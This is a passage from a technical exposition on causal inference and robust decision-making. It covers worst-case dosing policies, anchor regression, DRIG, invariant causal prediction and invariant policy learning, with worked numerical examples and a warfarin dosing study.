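The guarantee also now applies only to the average over hospitals. Patients in a hospital with a reversed marker still have only a 10% chance of the right dose. A health service responsible for overall results may accept this, but a hospital that doesn't know which way its marker points has more reason to consider the worst case when deciding whether the policy is safe for its own patients.

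### When later choices undo the plan

The worst-case rule can recommend different actions before and after an observation. Suppose γ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so that the maximin policy uses only X₂. For a case with x₂ = 0.2 and x₁ = −1, this policy prescribes action 0. Given x₁, the average of U lies between −0.5 and 0, depending on γ. The expected reward is therefore between −0.3 and 0.2 for action 0, and between −0.2 and 0.3 for action 1. Action 1 now has the better worst case, and a coin toss between the two actions is better still, with an expected reward of 0 for every γ. A decision maker who applies the worst-case rule again after seeing the case will therefore depart from the original policy.

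In the calculation for the plan, the opponent must pick one γ for all cases. Repeating the calculation for each case in effect lets the opponent pick a new γ every time.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that such reversals make worst-case preferences irrational. Their urn has 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportions. A $10 bet on "red or yellow" has an expected value of $6.67 whatever the proportions, while the expected value of "black or yellow" may be as low as $3.33. Suppose the bettor plans to take "red or yellow" but may switch from red to black after learning that the ball is not yellow. Black is then worth at least $3.33 and red may be worth nothing, so the bettor switches. If the plan involved a small fee that "black or yellow" did not, the bettor ends up with "black or yellow" minus the fee, which is worse than choosing "black or yellow"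 at the start, whatever the colour of the ball.

A bettor who foresees the switch can avoid the loss by refusing to learn whether the ball is yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider it absurd to turn down free information. The corresponding precaution in the running example would be not to measure X₁.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, agrees that walking into the loss is irrational but defends refusing the information. Being able to commit to a plan also has value, so a bettor who cannot commit may reasonably give up some information to gain that ability. More generally, Siniscalchi explains that a theory cannot allow every possible attitude to unknown probabilities while also having people stick to their plans and judge each decision only by what can still happen.

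A hospital that fixes its dosing policy in advance and applies it to every patient has made such a commitment, so the conflict need not arise. It does arise if doctors may override the policy by repeating the worst-case calculation at the bedside. Epstein and Schneider (2003) identify the sets of distributions for which the two calculations always agree. The set must be "rectangular", which means roughly that it allows every combination of the possible beliefs at one stage with the possible beliefs at the next, and the decision maker must update each distribution in it by Bayes' rule. In the running example, a rectangular set would let the relation between X₁ and U vary from case to case within one environment. This larger set removes the conflict, but it lowers the best guarantee below 0.798 and poorly describes a hospital whose patients all share the same γ.

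## When the causal predictor has the smallest worst-case error

In the running example, the policy that ignored X₁ became the maximin policy once the set contained an environment where X₁ was pure noise. A more general version of this result holds for prediction, where the theory is most complete. If the reward is minus the squared error of a guess at Y, the predictor with the highest robust value is the one with the smallest average squared error (hereafter "error") in its worst environment.

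### One environment without confounding is enough

In the prediction model of Christiansen and colleagues, Y := f(X) + ξ, where f is the causal function and ξ combines the effect of the hidden confounder H with the noise of Y. We can assume that ξ has mean 0, because any constant in it can be moved into f. The environments differ through interventions on X, which do not change H or the assignment of Y. Because H also influences X, ξ can be correlated with X. The best predictor for a single environment uses this correlation, while the causal predictor f(X) does not.

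For any other predictor g, the mistake Y − g(X) is the sum of f(X) − g(X) and ξ. Squaring and averaging in environment e gives

Eₑ[(Y − g(X))²] = Eₑ[(f(X) − g(X))²] + 2Eₑ[ξ(f(X) − g(X))] + E[ξ²].

The last term is the same in every environment. If g = f, the other two terms are zero, so the causal predictor has error E[ξ²] everywhere.

Now suppose that one environment in the set results from a confounding-removing intervention, which makes X independent of H and therefore of ξ. The middle term is then 0 in that environment, because it equals the average of ξ, which is 0, times the average of 2(f(X) − g(X)). The error of g is E[ξ²] plus a term that cannot be negative, so every predictor has a worst-case error of at least E[ξ²]. The causal predictor's error never exceeds E[ξ²], so it is minimax optimal whatever other interventions on X the set contains. Another predictor can tie with it only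 if it agrees with f on essentially all the values of X that occur in the confounding-removing environment.

Suppose an analyst predicts patients' responses from their doses, using records from doctors who chose doses based on impressions of the patients that they did not record. If a hospital that assigns doses at random might later use the predictor, the set of possible environments includes a confounding-removing one, so the theorem applies.

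Bühlmann uses results of this kind to characterise the causal parameter as the solution of a worst-case prediction problem, which avoids searching for a causal graph. This requires that the environments neither act on Y directly nor change the mechanism from X to Y. One of his examples uses data from ten countries to make predictions for all the others. The conditions must then hold in those other countries too, which the data from the ten cannot fully check.

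### Small and large shifts

Many sets contain no confounding-removing environment. Shifts, for instance, preserve the confounding. With a shift v, the earlier numerical example of confounding becomes

X := H + N_X + v, Y := X + H + N_Y,

where H and the noise terms have mean 0 and variance 1. The shift v is independent of them and has mean square s. The error of the predictor bX is

(2 − b)² + (1 − b)²(1 + s) + 1.

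Least squares, fitted to data without shifts, gives a slope of 1.5 and an error of 1.5 + 0.25s. The causal slope of 1 gives an error of 2 for every s. Least squares is therefore better when s is below 2 and worse when s is above 2.

If the set contains all shifts with mean square up to s, the worst case is the largest shift. Minimising the error under that shift gives a slope of 1 + 1/(2 + s) and a worst-case error of 1 + (1 + s)/(2 + s).

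| Largest mean square of the shift | Best slope | Worst error, best slope | Worst error, least squares | Worst error, causal slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 98 | 1.01 | 1.99 | 26 | 2 |

The best slope approaches 1 as s grows but doesn't reach it for any finite s. Large shifts make H such a small part of X that X is of little use for guessing H, although the confounding remains.

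With no limit on the shifts, the causal slope is the only minimax solution. Christiansen and colleagues prove this for linear models with several covariates, provided the set includes environments where the covariates vary by more than any given amount in every direction at once. (Formally, the smallest eigenvalue of E[XXᵀ] is unbounded over the set.) If g has the wrong coefficients, the first term of the risk decomposition grows without limit, while the middle term grows at most like its square root and cannot offset it. If large shifts affect only one of two covariates, a predictor can use the causal coefficient for that covariate and a non-causal one for the other without risking unlimited error.

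Minimizing worst-case regret instead of worst-case error still gives a slope of 1 when shifts are unlimited, because every other slope then has unlimited regret. The two criteria give different slopes when shifts are limited. If s is at most 2, minimizing worst-case regret gives a slope of about 1.35, while minimizing worst-case error gives 1.25.

### If the set is wrong

A predictor that beats the causal function in the worst case cannot be arbitrarily far from it. Christiansen and colleagues show that if the worst-case error of g is no higher than that of f, then

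Eₑ[(f(X) − g(X))²] ≤ 4 Var(ξ) in every environment of the set.

Let D² be the left-hand side of the bound. The error of g is at most E[ξ²] in each environment, so the first two terms of the decomposition sum to at most zero. The middle term is at least −2D times the standard deviation of ξ, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Therefore D is at most twice that standard deviation, and squaring gives the bound. The bound can be loose: in the shift example it is 8, while the actual distance for the minimax slope is 1/(2 + s), which is at most 0.5.

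The gain over the causal function also depends on assuming the right set of interventions. If the assumed set contains the true one, the minimax predictor for the assumed set still has a worst-case error no higher than that of the causal function, which has the same error in both sets. But Christiansen and colleagues show that if the true set contains interventions the modeller left out, the minimax predictor can do worse than the causal function, even in a linear model.

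In the shift example, the slope designed for shifts with mean square up to s can have a smaller error than the causal slope even if the shift is larger than expected, as long as the actual mean square is below 2s + 2. For s = 2, the designed slope is 1.25 and the limit is 6. If the actual mean square is 100, the designed slope has an error of about 7.9, compared with 2 for the causal slope.

That margin does not extend to misjudging the kind of intervention. Suppose there is no shift, but H's effect on X changes sign, so that X := −H + N_X, as with the reversed marker in the dosing story. The distribution of X is the same as before, but the slope of 1.25 now has an error of 2.63 and least squares has an error of 3.5. The causal slope still has an error of 2.

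The causal predictor's constant error depends on interventions not acting directly on H or Y. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where a shift in the hidden confounder makes the causal coefficient worse than ordinary least squares at every size of shift. The same happens in the model above if H moves by t, which raises X by t and Y by 2t. The causal slope then has an error of 2 + t², and least squares has an error of 1.5 + 0.25t². A slope of 2 is not the causal effect, but its error stays at 2 for every t. At t = 2 the three errors are 6, 2.5 and 2.

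### Anchor regression

These calculations assumed that the equations were known. Data without shifts would give a least-squares slope of 1.5 whether the causal slope was 1 with confounding or 1.5 without it. Anchor regression, proposed by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, gets further information from differences within the training data. It uses an anchor, an observed variable that no other variable influences, such as the hospital, the laboratory batch or the date. The anchor may affect the covariates, Y or the hidden variables. The method needs the anchor only in training.

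The model is linear. Each of X, Y and H is a weighted sum of the others, plus noise, plus a shift proportional to the anchor, and all variables have mean 0. For a coefficient vector b, let r = Y − bᵀX be the prediction's mistake, and let r̄ be the average mistake among cases with the same anchor value. Anchor regression chooses b to minimise

E[(r − r̄)²] + γE[r̄²].

The first term measures how much the mistakes vary within a hospital, and the second measures how far the hospitals' average mistakes are from zero. The penalty weight γ sets the importance of the second term relative to the first. It is unrelated to the coefficient γₑ in the running example.

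At γ = 0 the method leaves out differences between hospitals, which is equivalent to removing the anchor's effect from X and Y before fitting. At γ = 1 the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is least squares. As γ grows without limit, the method approaches two-stage least squares, which economists use with instrumental variables. An instrument affects Y only through the covariates and is unrelated to the hidden confounders. If the anchors are instruments and move the covariates in enough different directions, the limit is the causal coefficient vector.

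The main theorem explains what the values in between mean. For every b, the penalised objective equals the highest error of b over a set of shifts v. With a single anchor, the set contains shifts in the direction in which the anchor moved the variables in training, with a squared size of at most γ times the mean squared size of the training shifts. With several anchors, the same limit applies to the shift in every weighted sum of the variables. Setting γ = 5 therefore protects against shifts up to √5, or about 2.2, times as large as those in the training data.

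The proof relies on linearity, which makes the mistake r a weighted sum of the noise terms and the shifts, with weights that depend on b. In training, the noise produces r − r̄ and the anchor produces r̄. Under a new shift v, the noise still contributes E[(r − r̄)²], and the shift adds the square of its own weighted sum. This square is at most γE[r̄²], and some v in the set attains this maximum. The worst-case error therefore equals the objective, so the modeller can minimise it without knowing the equations.

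Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate this with an anchor that is −1 or 1 with equal probability and the equations X := Anchor + H + N_X and Y := X + 2H + N_Y. The slope for a given γ is 1 + 2/(2 + γ). The table shows the errors when a fixed shift replaces the anchor.

| Method | γ | Slope | Error, no shift | Error, shift of 1.8 | Error, shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor effect removed | 0 | 2 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 28.0 |
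| Least squares | 1 | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.3 |
| Anchor regression | 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.1 |
| Two-stage least squares | no limit | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.0 |

At a shift of 1.8, anchor regression with γ = 5 has a lower error than the other three methods, including the one that finds the true causal effect.

The theorem still holds when the anchor is not a valid instrument. If the anchor in this example enters the equation for H instead of the one for X, a unit shift raises X by 1 and Y by 3. The slope then rises from 2 towards 3 as γ grows. The method thus adapts to the shifts even if the modeller does not know which equation they enter, but the coefficient no longer measures the effect of X on Y. The guarantee covers only shifts in the directions in which the anchors moved the variables. If the hospitals in the training data differ only in their patients' ages, the guarantee does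 not cover a hospital with different equipment.

The penalty also has an interpretation that requires no causal model. If X, Y and the anchor are jointly normal, the objective is a quantile of the error across anchor values. With γ = 3.84, for example, the error is below the objective for 95% of anchor values. For non-normal data, Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend choosing γ by cross-validation, holding out all observations that share an anchor value together. This method assumes that future differences will resemble those in the training data.

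They tested this approach on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., which they predicted from temperature, humidity and wind speed, with the day as the anchor. They split the two years into five consecutive blocks and predicted each from the other four. Larger values of γ reduced the error on the days hardest to predict and slightly increased it on the easiest days, as the theory suggests. For the 90% quantile of the daily error, the best γ was about 2, which improved on least squares by 10%. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because it uses the γ that did best on the held-out blocks.

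Their other study is about finding associations that recur rather than about prediction. If γ = 0 and the limit of large γ give the same coefficients, so does every γ in between. Under further assumptions, including faithfulness and an anchor acting on each covariate, these coefficients are causal effects. Rothenhäusler and colleagues used data on 12,948 genes in 13 human tissues and ranked genes by how far their coefficients stayed from zero as γ varied from 0 to 1. The top associations in one tissue reappeared in other tissues more often than those from the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero. But γ = 1 is ordinary least squares, so the study does not test the protection against larger shifts that higher values of γ are meant to give. Prediction across tissues was very poor. The lasso explained 37% of the variance within a tissue on average, but in other tissues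 it did slightly worse than predicting the mean.

### When environments differ in spread

Anchor regression responds only to differences in averages. Suppose two laboratories supply equal amounts of data from the model in the shift example. The first has no shifts, and the second has random shifts with mean 0 and variance 4. The average mistake is then 0 in both laboratories for every slope, so the penalty is always 0 and anchor regression gives the pooled least-squares slope of 1.25 whatever γ is.

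Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, remove this restriction with a method called distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG). They keep the linear equations but let the noise in each environment have its own mean, spread and correlations. One environment must serve as a reference, with noise no larger than in any other in any direction. If Rₑ(b) is the error in environment e and R₀(b) the error in the reference, DRIG minimises

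R₀(b) + γ Σ wₑ(Rₑ(b) − R₀(b)),

where the weights wₑ sum to 1. With γ = 0 this is least squares in the reference environment, and with γ = 1 it is least squares on the pooled data. In the two-laboratory example the slope is 1 + 1/(2 + 2γ), which is 1.08 for γ = 5 and approaches the causal slope as γ grows.

Anchor regression with discrete anchors is the special case in which only the means shift. The worst-case theorem also carries over. In each environment, the error is the mean square of a weighted sum of the noise terms, so it depends only on the noise's matrix of second moments, which contains the average of every product of two noise terms. DRIG minimises the worst-case error over all noise distributions whose matrix is no larger than

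S₀ + γ Σ wₑ(Sₑ − S₀),

where Sₑ is the matrix for environment e. With two environments, anchor regression can protect against shifts in at most two directions, however many covariates there are. DRIG can protect against shifts in all directions if the second environment perturbs every variable. The guarantee allows interventions on Y and on hidden variables. The limit for large γ is the causal coefficient vector only if the interventions reach all the covariates and leave Y and the hidden variables alone.

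The set can still be too small. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) considers shifts outside it and proves that DRIG remains optimal if those shifts are infinitesimally small, but not if they are larger.

Shen and colleagues tested DRIG on data from experiments that altered one gene at a time in human retinal cells. They predicted one gene's activity from that of nine others, training on 11,485 unaltered cells and ten environments, each with one of these ten genes altered. In each test environment, a gene outside these ten had been altered. As γ increased, the highest error among 50 test environments fell, levelling off above about γ = 5. Anchor regression showed the same pattern with higher errors. A method that minimises the error in the worst training environment did less well than either. The 50 environments were those, out of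 several hundred, where least squares fitted to unaltered cells had performed worst, so the test measures protection in hard cases rather than typical performance.

In a second test, the methods predicted the heart rates of intensive-care patients. The training data came from 784 patients in four regions of the United States, and the test data came from 67 patients at a Boston hospital. DRIG had the lowest error for suitable values of γ, and anchor regression was no better than pooled least squares. The basic theorem did not apply because these data had no valid reference environment. The error on one small group of patients is also weak evidence about worst-case error.

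### Dropping linearity and the reference environment

In all the models so far, a unit change in X has the same effect on Y in every case. Kennerberg and Wit (2023), in *Optimal worst-risk minimization in structural equation models with random coefficients*, let the coefficients vary at random from case to case. A hidden variable can then strengthen or weaken the effect of a dose, whereas in the linear models it could only add to the response. The coefficients and noise must have the same joint distribution in every environment, and one environment must have no shifts. Shifts may act on Y as well as on X.

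For future shifts up to γ times as strong as a weighted combination of the observed ones, their formula for the worst-case error simplifies to

R₀(b) + γ(maxᵢ Rᵢ(b) − R₀(b)),

where R₀ is the error in the unshifted environment and Rᵢ the error in the i-th shifted one. DRIG has a weighted average where this formula has a maximum. The maximum removes the need to choose weights, but it makes the minimisation harder because a different environment can be the worst for each b. Kennerberg and Wit prove that, except in a negligible set of cases, there is a single best b and that it can be estimated consistently from data.

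*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) makes much weaker assumptions. It uses two training environments, neither of which has to be a reference, and assumes only that the variables have finite second moments. The relationships can be nonlinear, and the data need not come from a structural causal model. The predictor is still linear in its coefficients.

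Without a reference environment, the difference between the two errors may have no minimum, because one environment can have more variation in one covariate and the other environment in another. Berarducci and colleagues replace this difference with a penalty that treats variation in both directions as positive. The penalty is zero at the coefficients β* that solve

(G₁ − G₂)β* = Z₁ − Z₂,

where Gₑ contains the average products of the covariates with one another in environment e, and Zₑ their average products with Y. As γ grows from 0, the estimate moves from pooled least squares towards β*.

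The shift example shows when β* is causal. In an environment with shifts of mean square s, the average of X² is 2 + s and the average of XY is 3 + s. Least squares divides the second by the first and gets a slope above 1. β* instead divides the change in the second between two environments by the change in the first. The two changes are equal, so β* = 1. Confounding adds 1 to the average of XY in both environments, so it cancels in the subtraction. In general, β* is causal if the average product of each covariate with Y's causal residual is the same in both environments and the environments differ enough in every direction. The theorem also assumes that the average of Y given its direct causes is linear and does not change. In one of the paper's examples, a shift acts on Y itself, which breaks the condition on the average products. The causal coefficients are 1 and 0, but the estimates approach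 0.44 and −0.92 because the second covariate is an effect of Y and carries information about the shift.

The worst-case guarantee needs few assumptions because a linear predictor's error depends only on second moments, and a bound on those moments defines the uncertainty set. In anchor regression and DRIG, the equations describe how a larger version of a past shift would spread through the variables. Without these equations, there is less reason to expect a new environment to satisfy the bound.

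Berarducci and colleagues tested the method on the same retinal cells, training on the unaltered cells and on 1,120 cells with one of four predictor genes altered. By their approximate classification, 198 of the 417 test environments satisfied the bound for the γ that cross-validation selected, so more than half fell outside the guarantee. Least squares had the lower error in 75.3% of the test environments. Most differences were small, and the new method's larger gains came in a minority of environments.

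With only 100 cells from each training environment, least squares had the lower error in 22.8% of the test environments. Berarducci and colleagues attribute this to the greater sampling variability of least squares in small samples, so the robust predictor's advantage here is separate from any protection against new shifts. Their results with the full data are consistent with those of Shen and colleagues, who looked only at the 50 environments where least squares fitted to unaltered cells did worst. A robust predictor can reduce the largest errors and still have a higher error than least squares in most environments.

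## Policies that use only stable information

The robust predictors in the previous section keep every covariate and adjust its weight. Another approach is to find a set of covariates whose relation to the outcome is the same in every environment and ignore the rest. This approach doesn't require linear equations, and it has its own optimality theorem for policies.

### Invariant causal prediction

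*Causal inference using invariant prediction* introduced the approach as a way to find the causes of an outcome Y. If the environments do not change the assignment of Y and no hidden confounder influences both Y and its parents, the distribution of Y given its parents is the same in every environment. This idea goes back to Haavelmo, but Bühlmann notes that inferring causes from invariance is recent.

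For each subset of the covariates, including the empty one, invariant causal prediction tests whether Y has the same conditional distribution given that subset in all observed environments. It then returns the covariates that belong to every subset that passes.

As an example, let X := N_X, Y := X + N_Y and Z := Y + N_Z, where the noise terms are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. In a second environment, the variance of N_X is 4.

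| Covariates used | Average of Y, environment 1 | Average of Y, environment 2 | Remaining variance of Y, 1 and 2 | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2 and 5 | No |
| X | x | x | 1 and 1 | Yes |
| Z | 0.67z | 0.83z | 0.67 and 0.83 | No |
| X and Z | (x + z)/2 | (x + z)/2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Yes |

The two sets that pass have only X in common, so the method returns X, the true cause. Z is an effect of Y, but {X, Z} passes because neither environment changes the mechanism of Z.

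If each test wrongly rejects an invariant set at most 5% of the time, then with probability at least 95% the method returns only parents of Y. The set of all parents is invariant, so it is accepted with at least that probability. When it is accepted, the intersection of the accepted sets contains only parents. The guarantee depends on this one test, so it needs no correction for the number of subsets tested.

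Even with this guarantee, the method may find only some of the parents, or none. If the environments are identical, every subset passes, including the empty one, and the method returns nothing. Bühlmann explains that the power to find causes grows with the number and variety of environments. The known cases in which the method eventually finds all the parents require environments that perturb essentially every variable.

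### Invariant sets for policies

Saengkyongam and colleagues extend the idea to policies, which can create new connections between the environment and the reward. In the running example, a policy that uses X₁ creates the path e → X₁ → A → R. They therefore evaluate each set S of covariates in a graph where only the covariates in S have arrows into the action. The set is invariant if it d-separates the reward from the environment node e in that graph.

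In the running example, {X₂} blocks every path between e and R:

- On e → X₂ → R and e → X₂ → A → R, X₂ is the middle of a chain and belongs to the set.
- On e → X₁ ← U → R, X₁ is a collider outside the set, and nothing in the set is an effect of X₁.
- The path e → X₁ → A → R is absent, because this graph has no arrow from X₁ to A.

Conditioning on any set that contains X₁ opens the path through the collider, and conditioning on the empty set leaves e → X₂ → R open, so {X₂} is the only invariant set. In the dosing example, the empty set is invariant because the marker is a collider and has no effect on the response. The best policy that uses no covariates gives everyone the high dose.

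If S is invariant, then for any policy that uses only S, the distribution of the reward given S is the same in every environment, seen or unseen. In the running example, the reward under action 0 given X₂ = x₂ is normal with mean x₂ and variance 2 for all values of γₑ and αₑ.

An invariant set can include variables that do not cause the reward. Suppose the running example had a third covariate, X₃ := U + N₃, with the same mechanism in every environment. X₃ doesn't affect the reward, but it provides information about U that is equally reliable in all of them, so {X₂, X₃} is invariant. With αₑ = 0, adding X₃ to the policy raises its expected reward from 0.798 to 0.977 whatever the value of γₑ. Saengkyongam and colleagues give a similar example, in which a covariate affected by the hidden confounder can belong to an invariant set because the environment does not act on it.

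### The optimality theorem

An invariant policy here uses only the covariates in some invariant set. Let π* be the invariant policy with the highest total expected reward over the observed environments. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove two results about π*.

First, in every environment, π* has at least as high an expected reward as any context-free policy, meaning one that always takes the same action. For each value of the invariant covariates, the action that is best on average in the training data is also best on average in every other environment. Choosing the best action for each value therefore cannot be worse than choosing one action for all of them. In the running example with αₑ = 1, always taking action 0 earns 1, and following X₂ earns 1.17. A policy that relies on X₁ can do worse than a fixed action. With αₑ = 0 and γₑ = −3, the policy that uses X₂ + X₁/2 earns −0.21, while either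 fixed action earns 0.

The other result is that π* is maximin optimal under further assumptions. The main one is that every environment e has a confounding-removing counterpart f in the set, with the same distribution of the observed covariates. In f, the covariates that can't belong to any invariant set are independent of the hidden variables. For any policy π,

E_{π,f}[R] ≤ E_{π*,f}[R] = E_{π*,e}[R].

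The inequality holds because the unstable covariates provide no further information about the reward in f, so a policy that uses them gains no more than it would by randomising. The equality holds because the invariant covariates have the same distribution in e and f, and so does the reward given those covariates. The robust value of π is at most its expected reward in f, and therefore at most the expected reward of π* in e. Since this is true for every e, no policy has a higher robust value than π*.

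### What fails without each assumption

Both results require an invariant set to exist. None exists if the environment changes U directly, since no observed covariate can then block e → U → R. In the dosing example, this happens if the share of carriers differs between regions. There is also no invariant set if X₁ directly affects the reward, because leaving X₁ out of the set leaves e → X₁ → R open, and including it opens the path through the collider.

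The shift example in the previous section has this second structure, because X both causes Y and shares a hidden confounder with it. The causal slope still had a constant error there because the confounder's effect was added to Y. The theorem for policies allows the hidden variables to affect the reward in any way, so it cannot rely on their effect being additive.

Maximin optimality also requires every hidden variable to affect the reward directly. This ensures that one invariant set contains all the others. More stable information never makes the best policy worse, so this set is the best choice in every environment. Saengkyongam and colleagues describe a graph in which two hidden variables affect only the covariates. The sets {X₁, X₄} and {X₂, X₃} are both invariant, but no set of three or more covariates is. The pair that gives a higher reward in training may give a lower one in other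 environments, and the training data are not enough to determine which pair to use.

Without confounding-removing environments, unstable information may be worth using, as it was in the running example when γ stayed above 0.25. The confounding-removing counterparts also have to match the original environments. Suppose the only two environments are one with αₑ = 0 and γₑ = 1 and one with αₑ = 3 and γₑ = 0. The second is confounding-removing, but the policy that uses X₁ and the policy that ignores it both earn about 3 there because action 0 is nearly always right. Both do worst in the first environment, where using X₁ earns 0.977 and ignoring it earns 0.798.

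An exact counterpart of the environment with αₑ = 0 and γₑ = 1 would have X₁ := √2·N₁, so X₁ would still have variance 2 but would no longer depend on U. Such counterparts exist if the set contains arbitrary interventions on the covariates that the environment affects. But the argument above uses only the distribution of the invariant covariates, so including γₑ = 0 was enough in the earlier calculations, where X₂ had the same distribution in every environment.

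### When pooling the data is enough

If all the observed covariates together d-separate the reward from the environment, searching for invariant sets is unnecessary. This condition holds, for example, when the environment's changes involve no hidden confounder of the covariates and the reward. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that the ordinary approach is then maximin optimal. This approach is to pool the data from all the environments, estimate the average reward of each action for each combination of covariates, and choose the action with the highest estimate.

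Under this condition, an action's average reward for given covariates is the same in every environment, so the best action is too. Choosing that action gives the best policy in every environment, among policies that use the observed covariates. In principle, data from a single environment are enough to find this policy, as they would be in the dosing example if the hospitals measured the variant.

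Saengkyongam and colleagues conclude that invariance matters for policies only when relevant variables are hidden, which limits what causal methods can add. The proof assumes that the estimates become accurate over the whole range of the covariates as the data grow. A straight line fitted to a curved relation would violate this assumption, because the best-fitting line depends on which covariate values are common. A change in how common those values are could then make the learned policy worse even though no relevant variable is hidden.

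### Finding the sets from a log

The theorem assumes that the invariant sets are known. To find them from data, Saengkyongam and colleagues make two more assumptions. The first is a form of faithfulness, which rules out coincidental invariance. For instance, if an environment raised X₂ by 1 on average and lowered U by 1, the reward of each action would keep its distribution, and the empty set would pass a test for invariance despite the open paths. The second assumption, mentioned earlier, is that invariance across the observed environments carries over to the unseen ones. If γₑ is 1 in all the training environments and only αₑ varies, {X₁, X₂} passes the test, but the learned policy will fail where γₑ is −1.

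Their procedure also has to deal with the policy that produced the log. Suppose that policy takes action 0 when x₂ + x₁/2 is positive and action 1 otherwise, but does the opposite in a random tenth of cases. Among cases with x₂ = 0, the average reward is then 0.45 if γₑ = 1 and −0.45 if γₑ = −1. A direct test on the log would reject {X₂}, although {X₂} is invariant, because the logging policy used X₁. The procedure avoids this by making the log resemble one from a policy that uses only the covariates under test. For each subset S, it works as follows:

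1. Choose a test policy πˢ that uses only S, such as always taking one particular action. Under the assumptions above, a set that is invariant under one such policy is invariant under all of them, so one test policy is enough.
2. Give each record the weight πˢ(a | x)/π⁰(a | x), where π⁰ is the logging policy. From each environment, draw a smaller sample of distinct records, with the probability of each possible sample proportional to the product of its weights.
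3. Combine the samples, fit a model that predicts the reward from S, and compare its errors (the residuals) across environments. Saengkyongam and colleagues use the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the residuals and checks whether some environments tend to have higher ranks than others.
4. If the test does not reject S, return to the full log and estimate the average reward of each action given S by least squares, with each record weighted by 1/π⁰(a | x). The policy for S takes the action with the highest estimate.

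Among the sets that pass, the algorithm chooses the one whose policy has the highest estimated reward. If no set passes, it returns no policy.

The resampling in step 2 comes from *Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts* (2021). The more familiar method of weighting the records works for averages, as in the earlier evaluation of the marker-based policy, but the statistic in a test of invariance is generally not a weighted average. Resampling produces an ordinary dataset to which any test can be applied, but it loses data. The proof that the test keeps its error rate in large samples requires the resample to grow more slowly than the square root of the number of records in the log, which is only 100 for 10,000 records. *Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts* conjectures that larger resamples would be valid under further restrictions. Saengkyongam and colleagues choose the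 size with a heuristic from that paper.

### The choice of test policy

A badly chosen test policy can hide an unstable covariate. Suppose half the running example's data have γₑ = 1, the other half have γₑ = −1, and αₑ = 0 throughout. If the test policy always takes action 0, the opposite effects of X₁ cancel in the combined regression, which gives X₁ a weight of 0. The residuals are then U + Nᵣ and have the same distribution in both environments, so {X₁, X₂} passes the test no matter how large the log is. If the test policy instead takes action 0 when X₁ is positive and action 1 otherwise, the average reward is 0.56 in one environment and −0.56 in the other, and this difference remains in the residuals.

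Saengkyongam and colleagues propose searching for the test policy that gives the smallest p-value, the usual measure of how compatible the data are with invariance. They search on half of the log and run the test on the other half, because using the same records for both would reject too many invariant sets. An alternative that takes less computation is to test each constant action separately and correct for the number of tests. This detects cases where a difference under one action offsets a difference under another, but not the cancellation in the example above.

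Missed differences matter more here than in invariant causal prediction. There, an unstable set that passes by mistake can only shrink the intersection, so the method becomes less informative but keeps its guarantee. The policy algorithm instead selects the passing set with the highest reward in training, so it is likely to choose an unstable set that passes by mistake if the set's covariates predict the reward well in the training environments. Saengkyongam and colleagues also use their test with the intersection rule. In large samples, the covariates in the intersection are then direct or indirect causes of the reward with probability at least 95%, even with hidden variables.

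The number of subsets doubles with each additional covariate. Ten covariates have 1,024 subsets, and thirty have more than a billion. One remedy is to start by discarding covariates that don't help predict the reward. Another is a greedy search, which starts with the empty set and adds or removes one covariate at a time. It moves to the neighbouring set with the highest reward among those that pass, or to the one with the largest p-value if none passes. It may miss the best set.

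### Simulations

Saengkyongam and colleagues first tested the theory on simulated data in which they knew the invariant set. The equations resembled the running example but had three actions with randomly drawn coefficients. They trained an invariant policy on X₂ and a second policy on both X₁ and X₂, using 10,000 records from either two or six environments, and measured the regret of both in many new environments. The invariant policy's worst regret stayed limited, while the second policy's grew large in environments far from the training ones.

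The running example has the same pattern. Even someone who knew U exactly could gain at most 0.33 over the policy that uses X₂ alone, whatever the values of γₑ and αₑ. The regret of the policy that uses X₂ + X₁/2 has no upper limit, because X₁ outweighs X₂ when γₑ is large in magnitude. With αₑ = 10 and γₑ = −40, action 0 is almost always right, but this policy often takes action 1, so its regret is about 6.8.

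In a second simulation, the algorithm had to find the invariant set. Saengkyongam and colleagues repeated the test 500 times for each of the four subsets of X₁ and X₂, using 1,000 to 81,000 records. The test usually accepted {X₂} at every sample size, and it accepted the other sets less often as the number of records grew. For the same total number of records, it rejected unstable sets more often when the data came from more environments.

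### The warfarin study

Saengkyongam and colleagues tried the method on records of about 5,700 patients taking warfarin, collected by 21 research groups on four continents. The dataset doesn't include the continent, so they clustered the research groups by the racial composition of their patients and treated each of the four clusters as an environment. The covariates were the ten features that best predicted the right dose: four demographic, four clinical and two genetic.

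The actions were a low, medium or high dose. Because the records contain each patient's ideal dose, Y, the researchers could calculate the reward for any action. They simulated a log by choosing doses with a random policy based on body mass index, and gave the learning methods only the reward for the chosen dose. The preprint gives the reward as |Y − m(a)|, where m(a) is the median ideal dose in category a. A minus sign is evidently missing, since the printed formula gives higher rewards to doses further from the ideal, while the rest of the study treats a higher reward as better.

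In each round, the methods learned from three clusters and were tested on the fourth. The invariant method took the 20 sets with the largest p-values and kept the three with the highest estimated reward. One comparison method chose the three best sets without testing for invariance, and another used all ten features. All the methods performed about equally well in every test cluster. Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest that the clusters may not differ much in relevant ways. The result on pooling suggests a related explanation, that little of importance may have been hidden because the ten features included the two genetic factors.

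They also used the intersection rule to look for causes of the reward. It returned no covariates, which can happen when covariates are strongly correlated. A weaker form of the analysis found that at least one of race and the gene VKORC1 should be a cause. This is poor evidence about race, because they had used race to define the environments.

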